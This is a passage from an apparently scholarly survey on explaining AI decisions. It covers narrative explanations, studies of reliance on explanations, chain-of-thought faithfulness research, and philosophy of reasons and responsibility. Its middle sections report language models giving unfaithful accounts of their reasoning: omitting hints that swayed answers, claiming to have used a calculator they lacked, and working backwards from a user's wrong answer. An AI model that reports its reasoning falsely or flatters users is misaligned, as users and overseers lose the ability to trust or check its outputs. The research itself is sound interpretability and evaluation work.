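Software can catch some of these mistakes. In 2024, Timour Ichmoukhamedov, James Hinns and Martens proposed checking whether a narrative gives the features the same order, signs and values as the attributions. This check would expose a reversed sign, but not a mistake in the attributions themselves.

### Measuring how much a text resembles a story

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* presents seven measures for automatically telling whether a text is a narrative or only a description. All seven build on perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text's words well.

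One measure is the proportion by which perplexity rises when a program shuffles the sentences. Shuffling should damage a story more than a list. Another divides the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of perplexity, which rewards wording that is varied but still predictable. The other five have the form

r / q²

where r describes how slowly the text becomes predictable as its sentences accumulate, and q is the share of some ingredient of stories, such as connecting words or verbs. The paper calculates all seven for a description and a narrative of one loan:

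| Measure | Better score | Description | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity after shuffling | Higher | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Varied but predictable wording | Higher | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| r / q², distinct word pairs | Lower | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| r / q², connectives | Lower | 25.10 | 16.55 |
| r / q², cause-and-effect markers | Lower | Undefined | 222.57 |
| r / q², distinct words | Lower | 0.80 | 0.37 |
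| r / q², verbs | Lower | 17.58 | 13.87 |

The description's score is undefined because the description contains no cause-and-effect markers, so q is zero. The narrative contains one, "as a result". If r stayed the same, doubling the share of such markers would cut the score to a quarter, whether or not an added "therefore" joined two true claims.

Across six datasets, the measures generally gave worse scores to texts from fixed templates than to texts from language models, so they can detect list-like prose. But they don't reliably detect empty prose. To show that older measures can give empty text good scores, the paper includes a text made of sentences such as "Therefore, the outcome is what it is", which has a distinct-pair share of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37. From those figures, the paper's own measure of varied but predictable wording gives a score of 0.31, the same as for the real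 narrative.

### Trust, reliance and the cost of checking

Social psychologists have found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether empty explanations from software have a similar effect, using a program that recommended food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which received no explanation, a real one, or a "placebic" one that contained no information. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a difference, so the result is suggestive at best.

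In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied what people did as well as how much they trusted the system. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) cite several other studies in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

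Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve unaided but the explanation made the answer easy to check. Overreliance also depended on how much money participants stood to gain from a correct answer.

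The refused man knows his own repayments, so he can check the claim about his margin, much as someone can check a route through a maze by following it. He can't check whether people like him default, or whether his debt added 0.30. Unlike the participants in these experiments, who chose whether to follow advice, he is dealing with a bank that has already acted on its model's output. The danger for him is that a persuasive story leads him to give up a challenge he could have won.

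These studies don't show what the story form does by itself, since a story usually contains claims that a list lacks. Deng and colleagues removed that difference in a September 2026 experiment. They wrote a list of causal facts about private tutoring and another about interest rates. From each list, their software generated a direct text and a story with a fictional character, which differed in length by less than 10%. They randomly assigned 240 people to read either the direct texts or the stories and then answer six questions about causes.

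Readers of the stories got 91.5% of the answers right, and readers of the direct texts 87.9%. The difference was not statistically significant in the main planned analysis, where the estimated odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with stories (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10). A second analysis did show a significant benefit. More than three quarters of participants answered every question correctly, so neither text could raise scores much.

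The stories made readers feel more present in the situation, raising the average rating from 5.22 to 5.77 out of 7. They did not increase trust, which averaged 5.57 for the stories and 5.73 for the direct texts. That difference could easily be due to chance. So a story can present the same facts as a direct text without making people more trusting, though the participants were rating a teaching example and had nothing at stake.

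Deng and colleagues also let 24 other people switch freely between a causal diagram, a direct text and a story. Twenty used the direct text to check precise relationships. Many found the story useful for understanding why unfamiliar things were connected, but seven found its characters or plot distracting. One described getting a first idea from the story and then confirming it with the direct text, which applicants cannot do if a bank sends them only a story.

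### Answering to the model and to the person

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, start from how people already judge whether a product review is fake. They interviewed ten people, who distrusted long, polished or relentlessly positive reviews and trusted short ones that mentioned faults. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and give reasons of this sort. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

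Each of 166 participants saw six reviews, with this written explanation beside an older kind that highlights the words that most influenced a classifier. They compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (the written explanation much better). On average, they preferred the written explanations on every quality, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for requiring less mental effort.

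This is strong evidence of what people prefer, but of little else. Ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so participants were probably reporting one overall impression. The two kinds of explanation also came from different classifiers. More importantly, ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so no participant could be misled by a good explanation of a wrong output. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness or what people did afterwards.

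One of their explanations calls it a contradiction that a reviewer bought the same toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. The reader can check this claim against the review, which is impossible with a highlighted word whose meaning nobody explains. But the reason is weak, because a parent can easily buy the same toy for two children. An explanation built on what people already believe will also be most convincing where it repeats their mistakes, and some of the interviewees had found that their own rules of thumb failed. One had believed that fake reviews were long and polished until the classifications showed otherwise.

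Naveed and colleagues recognise the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations, but they also think a faithful explanation is little use to a shopper who can't understand it. Their participants wanted to know both why the classifier had called a review fake and why the review was fake. They therefore propose "double accountability", which requires an explanation to have both model-fit (it makes the system's procedure intelligible and checkable) and world-fit (it ties the output to evidence that people can assess). They recommend testing for each. The test for world-fit would check whether users can work out why the evidence warrants the decision, and contest the decision when it doesn't.

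This demand comes close to requiring that an explanation also justify the decision. Yet the man's letter could meet both standards in separate sentences. "Your debt counted most against you" fits the model, and "high debt leaves little margin" fits what is known about many borrowers. The man with the generous brother would still have been refused for a reason that doesn't apply to him. To rule this out, the refusal has to depend on the same consideration that justifies it. If a thin margin justifies the refusal, then the refusal should depend on whether his margin is thin.

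### Reasons for the person who is owed them

Critics might conclude that the bank should justify its refusals with repayment data and treat the wording of its letters as a courtesy. Defenders of human-centred explanation can reply that a justification is often owed to somebody, and that choosing words that person can understand is part of justifying the decision. The bank's repayment data may show that refusing the man was reasonable, but on this view nobody has justified the refusal *to him* until he has heard the reasons in a form he can understand.

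Some moral philosophy supports explaining credit decisions in this way. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) ties right and wrong to whether people could justify their conduct to others on grounds those others could not reasonably reject. A bank might pass this test without explaining anything to an applicant, because the test concerns what people could reject, not what they have been told. But an applicant who never hears the bank's reasons in words he understands cannot point out one that he could reasonably reject.

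The wording of an explanation affects which mistakes an applicant can find. He may have nothing to say if the bank tells him that his debt ratio exceeds a threshold. But if it tells him that it believes his repayments take up most of his spare income, he can reply that he pays his brother $100 a month.

This defence seems right, but it supports translating the bank's reasons, not inventing them. Understanding a false reason doesn't make it a good one, or make the bank's decision depend on a reason the bank never considered.

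A bank might keep to that limit by adapting the software that Deng and colleagues built. The facts go into a ledger before anyone generates a text. Fixed rules then check the text's numbers, directions and coverage and look for unsupported causal claims, and a researcher reads the result. In a bank's version, a credit officer could enter the reason debt matters, the repayment records that support it and each applicant's monthly repayments. A story could then mention a thin margin only where the ledger showed one. For the man who borrowed from his brother, the check would fail before the letter went out, and the officer would have to find another reason to refuse him or approve the loan.

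## Language models' accounts of their own answers

The language model that wrote the refused man's letter was explaining another model's score. People also ask language models to explain their own answers, and nearly always get a fluent explanation. What people can learn from the explanation depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

### After the answer and before it

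A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. If someone asks a chatbot how it reached an answer it has already given, the model generates the explanation from text that includes that answer. The explanation can't have influenced the answer, and it may have little to do with what did.

The reasons a language model gives for an answer can be only loosely connected to how the answer was chosen. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the opposite of its choice into the start of its reply and let it continue. In 88% of cases, it argued for the inserted choice.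 Those arguments can't have been the reason for the choice, because the researchers had made it. When they inserted a factual mistake instead, the model nearly always corrected it or ended its reply.

A **chain of thought** is text that a model writes before its answer, so the answer can depend on it. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

A chain of thought seems to belong to all three types of explanation. It looks intrinsic because it appears to be the reasoning that produces the answer, and human-centred because it reads like someone describing, in ordinary sentences, how they tried one approach, noticed a mistake and tried another. But it may also be post-hoc, even though it is written before the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues showing that models decide on answers before they generate any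 reasoning, in which case the chain explains a decision already made.

Even a faithful chain shows only the tokens the model produced, not how a network with billions of weights computed each one. The pneumonia model could be read in full because its curves were its whole calculation.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer, so they test whether its chain of thought is faithful by introducing an influence they know about. They ask a question, then ask it again with something added that favours one option. If the answer changes, the addition was probably responsible, and a faithful chain should mention it.

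In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that favoured a particular answer. Some prompts included sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). In others, the user suggested an answer. On 13 kinds of reasoning task, pushing the models towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' chains of thought contained ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers read mentioned what had biased the answer.

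Those were not reasoning models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used six types of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Leaving aside a correction for answers that change by chance, they calculated

faithfulness = chains that mention the hint / answers that switched to the hinted option

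When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of its chains of thought on average, and R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave some other account of how they had reached the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) extended such tests to open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that faithfulness in these tests ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models, and depended more on a model's training than on its size.

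It also cites a finding that one common kind of training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while leaving accuracy unchanged. This training rewards the model whenever software confirms that its final answer is correct, whether or not the chain is faithful, so the chain can stop reflecting how the model produces the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the placement and wording of a cue affect how faithful the chain of thought is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that the chain of thought and the answer shown to the user can differ in faithfulness, so someone who reads only one may miss an admission in the other.

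These tests check only whether a chain omits one particular influence, so a score of 25% does not mean that three quarters of a chain's content is false. A chain that leaves the influence out may still contain real working. But the omission matters a great deal for justification, because it hides an undercutting defeater. A reader who learned that the model had switched to (A) because a professor favoured it would have much less reason to be persuaded by the argument for (A) that followed.

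The problem may be getting worse. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chains of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, are substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint tests show that a chain has left something out, but not what the model did instead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find out by tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They traced each output in three steps:

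1. They trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model. A single artificial neuron in Claude often takes part in several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. The stand-in replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many correspond to something a person can name, and the researchers labelled them by looking at texts that activate them.
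2. They ran a prompt and drew a graph of which features had strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They removed the minor ones and grouped similar ones by hand.
3. They tested the graph on Claude itself, by suppressing or replacing some of the features and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas, a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

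For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum as near 92 by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". The other used only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method children learn at school, but the graph for this longer conversation contained the same two routes as before.

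Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude's account of how it adds doesn't match how it actually adds because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add in a different way during training. Something similar may have been true of the doctors Clancey interviewed, who struggled to say why their own rules were correct.

The researchers also found that the features for 6 and 9 were active in text that doesn't look like addition. In one example, Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the missing date was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted date changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the table.

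The evidence that Claude did not carry the 1 is weaker, because the tracing leaves a lot out. The stand-in model doesn't reproduce Claude perfectly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. The method also takes as given the workings of attention, the part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trace is itself a post-hoc explanation made with a separate model, so researchers have to test its faithfulness, as they would with LIME. With a trace, though, they can intervene on the network's internal values as well as its inputs.

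### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to compare three chains of thought. In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, so the chain was faithful.

In the second case, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and Claude seems to have guessed.

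In the third and most troubling chain, Claude needed the same cosine and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's chain arrived at the new one. In the square root problem, Claude kept to the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

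In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8. A user who read the chain would think Claude had confirmed the 4 independently, when Claude had only repeated it.

The graph doesn't show why Claude attended to the user's answer, because the method doesn't trace attention. The researchers also chose these problems knowing what they expected to find. An auditor looking for unfaithful chains of thought among millions of ordinary conversations would have a much harder job.

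### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues studied which of its internal representations a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of internal values that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They could then check which patterns were present at a given moment to list the words the model was ready to use, whether or not it wrote them.

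These patterns influence the model's answers. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They also tested whether these patterns are especially important for reports. They asked Claude to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to change the answer by altering Claude's internal representation. The reportable patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but swapping that part moved the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

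Much of the model's work does not depend on these patterns. In one experiment, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude said the language was French when asked to name it, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it was not relying on the pattern it used to report the language to keep writing in Spanish.

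In another experiment, Claude broke its lines at about the right width without any reportable pattern for a number. When the researchers asked how long a line was, patterns for numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Swapping those patterns could change the answer to 65, but did not change where Claude broke the line. So a model can sometimes put information into a reportable form when asked, even though that form played no part in its earlier behaviour, and its report may be correct without describing how it produced that behaviour.

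This may help explain the addition example. When a larger Claude model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order. A model might therefore report accurately that it passed through 21 and still give a false account of how it added 4 and 17. Neither study tested this directly.

The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and it doesn't show how they relate. It could miss a plan that takes a sentence to state.

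### Can a language model explain itself?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models' accounts of their own answers are not explanations. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, it runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the weights, training data or internal values that produced the answer. If the model has no access to these, Sarkar says, its account cannot, even in theory, reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still only predicted text. He calls such accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

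Two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in legal databases. The main problem was a lack of evidence that the case existed, rather than unfaithfulness, and a second output from the same model added almost no evidence. Searching one of the databases would have settled the question.

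Sarkar's claim of impossibility seems too strong. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention lets a model retrieve internal values from earlier in a conversation, so a later explanation can in principle draw on the process that produced the answer. In one experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning" while it processed the prompt. In most trials, the model named the word, so some reports depend on the internal state they describe. But the addition example shows that a model can produce a confident account without using whatever access it has, and a user can't tell which kind of account they are reading.

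A second reply is that a chain of thought, unlike the explanations Sarkar mainly considers, comes before the answer and can shape it. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the reportable patterns while Claude solved school maths problems, its performance suffered much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If they are right, the written steps are part of how it gets the answer.

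Hint tests may understate how often this happens, since a model can copy a hinted answer without working through the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative even when they fail such tests. When a model could only use a hint by working through several steps, it almost always wrote those steps down.

However, researchers have found that some reasoning steps don't affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study that corrupted individual steps in chains of reasoning and measured the effect on the answer. Beyond about 70–85% of the way through a chain, corrupting a step no longer affected the answer.

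A chain that shapes the answer can still mislead. In the cosine problem, the figure of 0.8 may well have led Claude to write 4, since Claude had to multiply that figure by 5, but the chain hid where the 0.8 came from. A reader can rely on a chain only if the answer depends on the steps and each step comes from the grounds the chain gives for it.

Sarkar thinks these accounts can still help people think critically, provided the software makes clear what they are. He proposes that a chatbot should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. He also notes that people often care more about whether an output is correct than how the model produced it. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, for instance, the user needs to know what the formula does.

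### Sound arguments and honest reports of bad ones

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is unfaithful, but it does justify the answer, 95. Anyone can confirm the answer by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A faithful account would have been a weaker argument. "About 92, and ends in 5" gives the right answer only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so the account would also have to show that the estimate was that close.

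An account can also fail in the opposite way, by accurately reporting a bad reason. If Claude had written that it chose 0.8 because the user's answer was 4, the account would have been faithful but would have given the user no reason to believe the 4. It would still have been far more useful than what Claude wrote, because the user would have known to check the sum.

| | The account supports the answer | The account does not support the answer |
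|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Finding the square root of 0.64 from the root of 64 | Admitting that 0.8 came from the user's own answer |
| **Unfaithful** | Carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59 | Claiming to have used a calculator for the cosine |

The school method works as a justification because it is complete, so a reader can accept it without trusting Claude. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Most arguments that people get from language models require some trust in the model, so it matters more whether they are faithful to how the model reached its answer.

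An explanation that a model writes after its answer can match what produced the answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain on the right side of her abdomen. Claude had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and then wrote that her symptoms suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph showed that her pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for pre-eclampsia, which led to the question about her vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would point to a gallbladder problem.

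In another example, a 45-year-old man had been getting short of breath for a month and had swollen ankles. Claude chose to ask about chest pain, writing that it could indicate a heart attack or other acute heart trouble and would significantly change how doctors should proceed. But the features for acute heart trouble had received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had compared the possible diagnoses.

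Both explanations are medically sensible, and a doctor could confirm their claims. But neither lists every question Claude might have suggested and shows why this one was best, so a doctor who accepts the suggestion is relying on Claude to have weighed the alternatives. If Claude didn't weigh them but, for example, habitually suggests asking about chest pain whenever a patient is short of breath, the doctor has less reason to rely on the suggestion, even though everything in the explanation is true.

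### Holding a model to what it wrote

Faithfulness is about what produced an answer, while the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reasons is more about what happens after someone gives a reason. As *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) describes his account, a person who gives a reason undertakes a commitment. If that commitment turns out to be incompatible with something else, she can lose her entitlement to it, and then she has to repair or withdraw what she said.

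Suppose a loan officer says she refused a man a loan because his debt leaves him little money for new repayments. She is committed to treating similar applicants the same way, or to saying how they differ. If he shows her that he repays his brother only $100 a month, she has to give up that reason, and the refusal too if she has no other reason for it.

Muhammad applied this standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested it by having the model discuss the question in more morally loaded terms, then asking it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic assumptions. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but he found that it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". One philosopher's reading of one conversation doesn't show how models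 behave in general, but the test is a good one and others could repeat it on a larger scale.

To pass, a model would have to give up a reason when someone raises a good objection and keep it when the objection is bad. The test needs bad objections as well as good ones, because a model that agreed with everything would seem open to correction if it were given only good ones. Claude has worked backwards from a user's wrong answer, which suggests that this is a real danger.

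If the model withdraws the only reason that supported its answer, the answer should also change. An unfaithful account is likely to fail this test, because a model can usually withdraw a reason that played no part in producing an answer without changing the answer. Brandom's test therefore raises the question of basing again.

The commitment would also have to last. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can withdraw a claim in one chat and repeat it to someone else in another. A company could partly fix this by recording withdrawn claims and giving the model the record in later conversations, but then keeping the commitment would depend in large part on the company.

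*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* also draws on Brandom. It argues that current models only conform to regularities in how people use reasons, without responding to the norms behind them. Someone could make this objection however well a model behaved, so tests like Muhammad's aren't enough to support it. The objection depends on what responding to a norm involves beyond complying with it, a question close to the dispute over whether models can have motivating reasons.

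Muhammad's conclusion is more modest. He regards models' explanations as tools that people can use when they reason with each other, and doesn't think it is clear that the models themselves take part. For example, a doctor can check Claude's argument about pre-eclampsia against the patient's symptoms and give it as her own reason for ordering a test. She is then the one who has to defend it or take it back.

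## A hiring recommendation and the dispute over whether AI has reasons

A doctor who orders a test because of Claude's argument has to defend that decision if the test turns out to be a mistake. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI system's output leads to harm, there should usually be a person who has to answer for it, as the doctor does. They also think this person needs to know the system's reasons, but other philosophers deny that it has any.

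In their example, a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. April, a Black woman, applies for a management position, and the system ranks her last because of her race and sex. Herbert is the manager responsible for hiring.

### From the responsibility gap to explanations

April could blame Herbert and take legal action if he had rejected her himself because she is a Black woman, but there may be nobody she can fairly blame if a fully automated system rejects her. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

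Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing it. The first is that people who can be blamed have an incentive to be careful. The second is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Nobody harmed Berta, but many people set up and used the system that harmed April, and it seems she should be able to demand that one of them admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

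Baum and colleagues doubt that we can always blame the developers or whoever bought the system. So many people contribute to such a system that each of them can blame the others. Even a thoroughly tested system can go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of features that nobody could have foreseen. And if the system is the best that anyone could have built, and fairer overall than human managers, it is hard to say that the people who built or bought it did anything wrong.

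So they recommend keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who sees each recommendation, can reject it, and makes the final decision. They allow exceptions, such as for self-driving cars that have no time to hand over control.

Giving Herbert the final decision isn't enough, because people are responsible for what they do only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Suppose a woman turns on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for flipping the switch, but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows the system's recommendation without knowing what it was based on, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. He also has good grounds for trusting the system, because an independent body has accredited it. He therefore isn't to blame for the discrimination, and the responsibility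 gap remains.

If an explanation shows Herbert that the system marked April down for her race, he can't follow its recommendation innocently. More likely, the system used features that stand in for race, such as her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system ranked similar candidates from elsewhere. He may never be certain, but he will know that he could be discriminating if he follows the recommendation.

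This part of the argument doesn't require the system to have reasons. An accurate list of causes would be enough, because Herbert only needs to find out that something improper affected the ranking.

### When Herbert disagrees with the system

Reasons matter more in a second version of the story, in which April makes the system's top ten but isn't one of the three candidates it recommends. Herbert has already read the ten applications and put her in his own top three. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good reasons to keep considering her, but he could be persuaded that he is wrong.

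If Herbert sees only the ranking, he can't tell whether it reflects a fault in the system or a pattern he missed. Baum and colleagues suggest the pattern might be that people with April's combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. In that case, her qualifications together would be a reason not to hire her, even though each one alone would be a reason to hire her.

They conclude that without an explanation, either decision Herbert makes will be arbitrary. He can't know whether he is wronging April by rejecting her or harming the company by keeping her, so he isn't responsible for doing either. They answer the possible objection that such disagreements are rare by saying there is no point in having a system that is useful only when it agrees with Herbert.

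Both claims seem too strong, because Herbert can learn something from the system's track record. Suppose he is right about whether a candidate belongs in the top three 70% of the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Following the AI's recommendation would not be arbitrary. When Herbert and the AI agree, the probability that both are right is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), so his confidence rises from 70% to about 90%, which might save him another round of interviews.

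But a good track record wouldn't reassure April. The 80% is an average over all candidates, and the system could achieve it while treating Black women very badly, since few of them apply. Even if the figure held for her, Herbert still wouldn't know whether he was discriminating. So he may not need an explanation to make a sensible bet on the best candidate, but he may well need one to be responsible for how he treats April.

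Suppose he does get one, and it cites the pattern of people leaving early. He can check the company's records to see whether the pattern is real and why those people left. If they left because the company treated them badly, the pattern is a reason to change the company, not to reject April. Similarly, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was real but depended on how hospitals had treated the patients.

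### Reasons for, reasons against and disablers

Baum and colleagues distinguish two ways Herbert and the system might disagree. They might differ on the facts, for example if Herbert wrongly believes that April has more experience than the others. Or they might agree on the facts but disagree about what those facts count for.

To illustrate the second, they imagine that April got into Yale because her mother paid a bribe. The system treats the bribe as a *disabler*, a fact that stops another fact from counting as a reason, so her time at Yale no longer counts in her favour. The system also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, whom they describe as a person of low moral character, agrees that Yale no longer counts. But he thinks a rich family willing to pay bribes would be an asset to the company, so for him the bribe is a reason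 to hire her.

A counterfactual explanation wouldn't help Herbert much. "If her mother had not paid a bribe, the system would have recommended April" could be true because the bribe disables another reason, because it counts against April, or both. Herbert accepts the first role and rejects the second, so he needs to know which one the bribe played. Baum and colleagues therefore want an explanation to include the facts that mattered most, along with each fact's role and weight.

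The usual attribution methods don't provide this. A LIME explanation with one term per feature can't represent a degree that counts only when there was no bribe, just as it couldn't represent the joint effect of the refused man's income and debt. Baum and colleagues still base their proposal on LIME. They suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations as the original in similar cases, and whose reasons people can identify. Such a system would need terms for combinations of features. It could also match the original's recommendations while relying on different facts, which was Rudin's complaint about the simple model that journalists fitted to COMPAS.

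The bribe also shows that someone can be responsible for a decision without being justified in making it. If Herbert hires April for her family's willingness to pay bribes, he knows what he is doing and is fully responsible for it, but his reason is bad. Baum and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The explanations they want would give the system's motivating reasons, and Herbert would have to judge whether those correspond to good normative reasons.

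They use "motivating reason" to mean any information that plays the right role in producing a recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

### Why a council doesn't publish brain scans

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also thinks it is useful to explain AI outputs as if they had reasons behind them. He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains before the vote and publish the images, but residents would learn much more from a short statement that the council wanted to protect the area's parks and believed the ban was necessary to do so. This statement leaves out almost everything that went on in the members' brains, but residents can use it to judge whether the ban was justified.

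Zerilli argues that an explanation of an AI system's output can leave out just as much. The explanation need not describe the network's calculations completely, or even match how they work.

Zerilli relies on what Dennett calls the intentional stance. You could predict a chess computer's next move by studying the physics of its circuits or the code of its program, but it is far easier to treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules and the positions of the pieces. Zerilli argues that something in the machine plays the same role in predicting and interpreting its behaviour as beliefs and desires play for a person. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires.

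Zerilli applies this to a network that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. Its beliefs include the facts about each prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. Suppose it has learned to rate prisoners as high risk only if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 on a seriousness scale of 1 to 10. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will give a low rating to an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7. The network's desire is just to give prisoners risk scores that fit its beliefs. Zerilli concedes that such desires are rather trivial.

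He thinks an explanation will often be enough for judging an output if it has a structure like that of beliefs and desires, which makes it short enough to understand, and if it predicts the system's behaviour. He would require these predictions to be at least as accurate as those people can make from the reasons human decision-makers give.

One of his examples is the classifier that told wolves from huskies. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is enough for anyone to reject its reason for the label. Likewise, a prisoner could challenge a high risk score if he knew that it rested on his Hispanic heritage and a brother's conviction for picketing.

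Zerilli supports his view with an argument from parity. Companies and governments are giving machines jobs that people used to do, and a brain is at least as hard to understand as a neural network. He says that if we judge people's decisions by their beliefs and desires, we should accept the same kind of explanation for machines' decisions unless there is a special reason not to.

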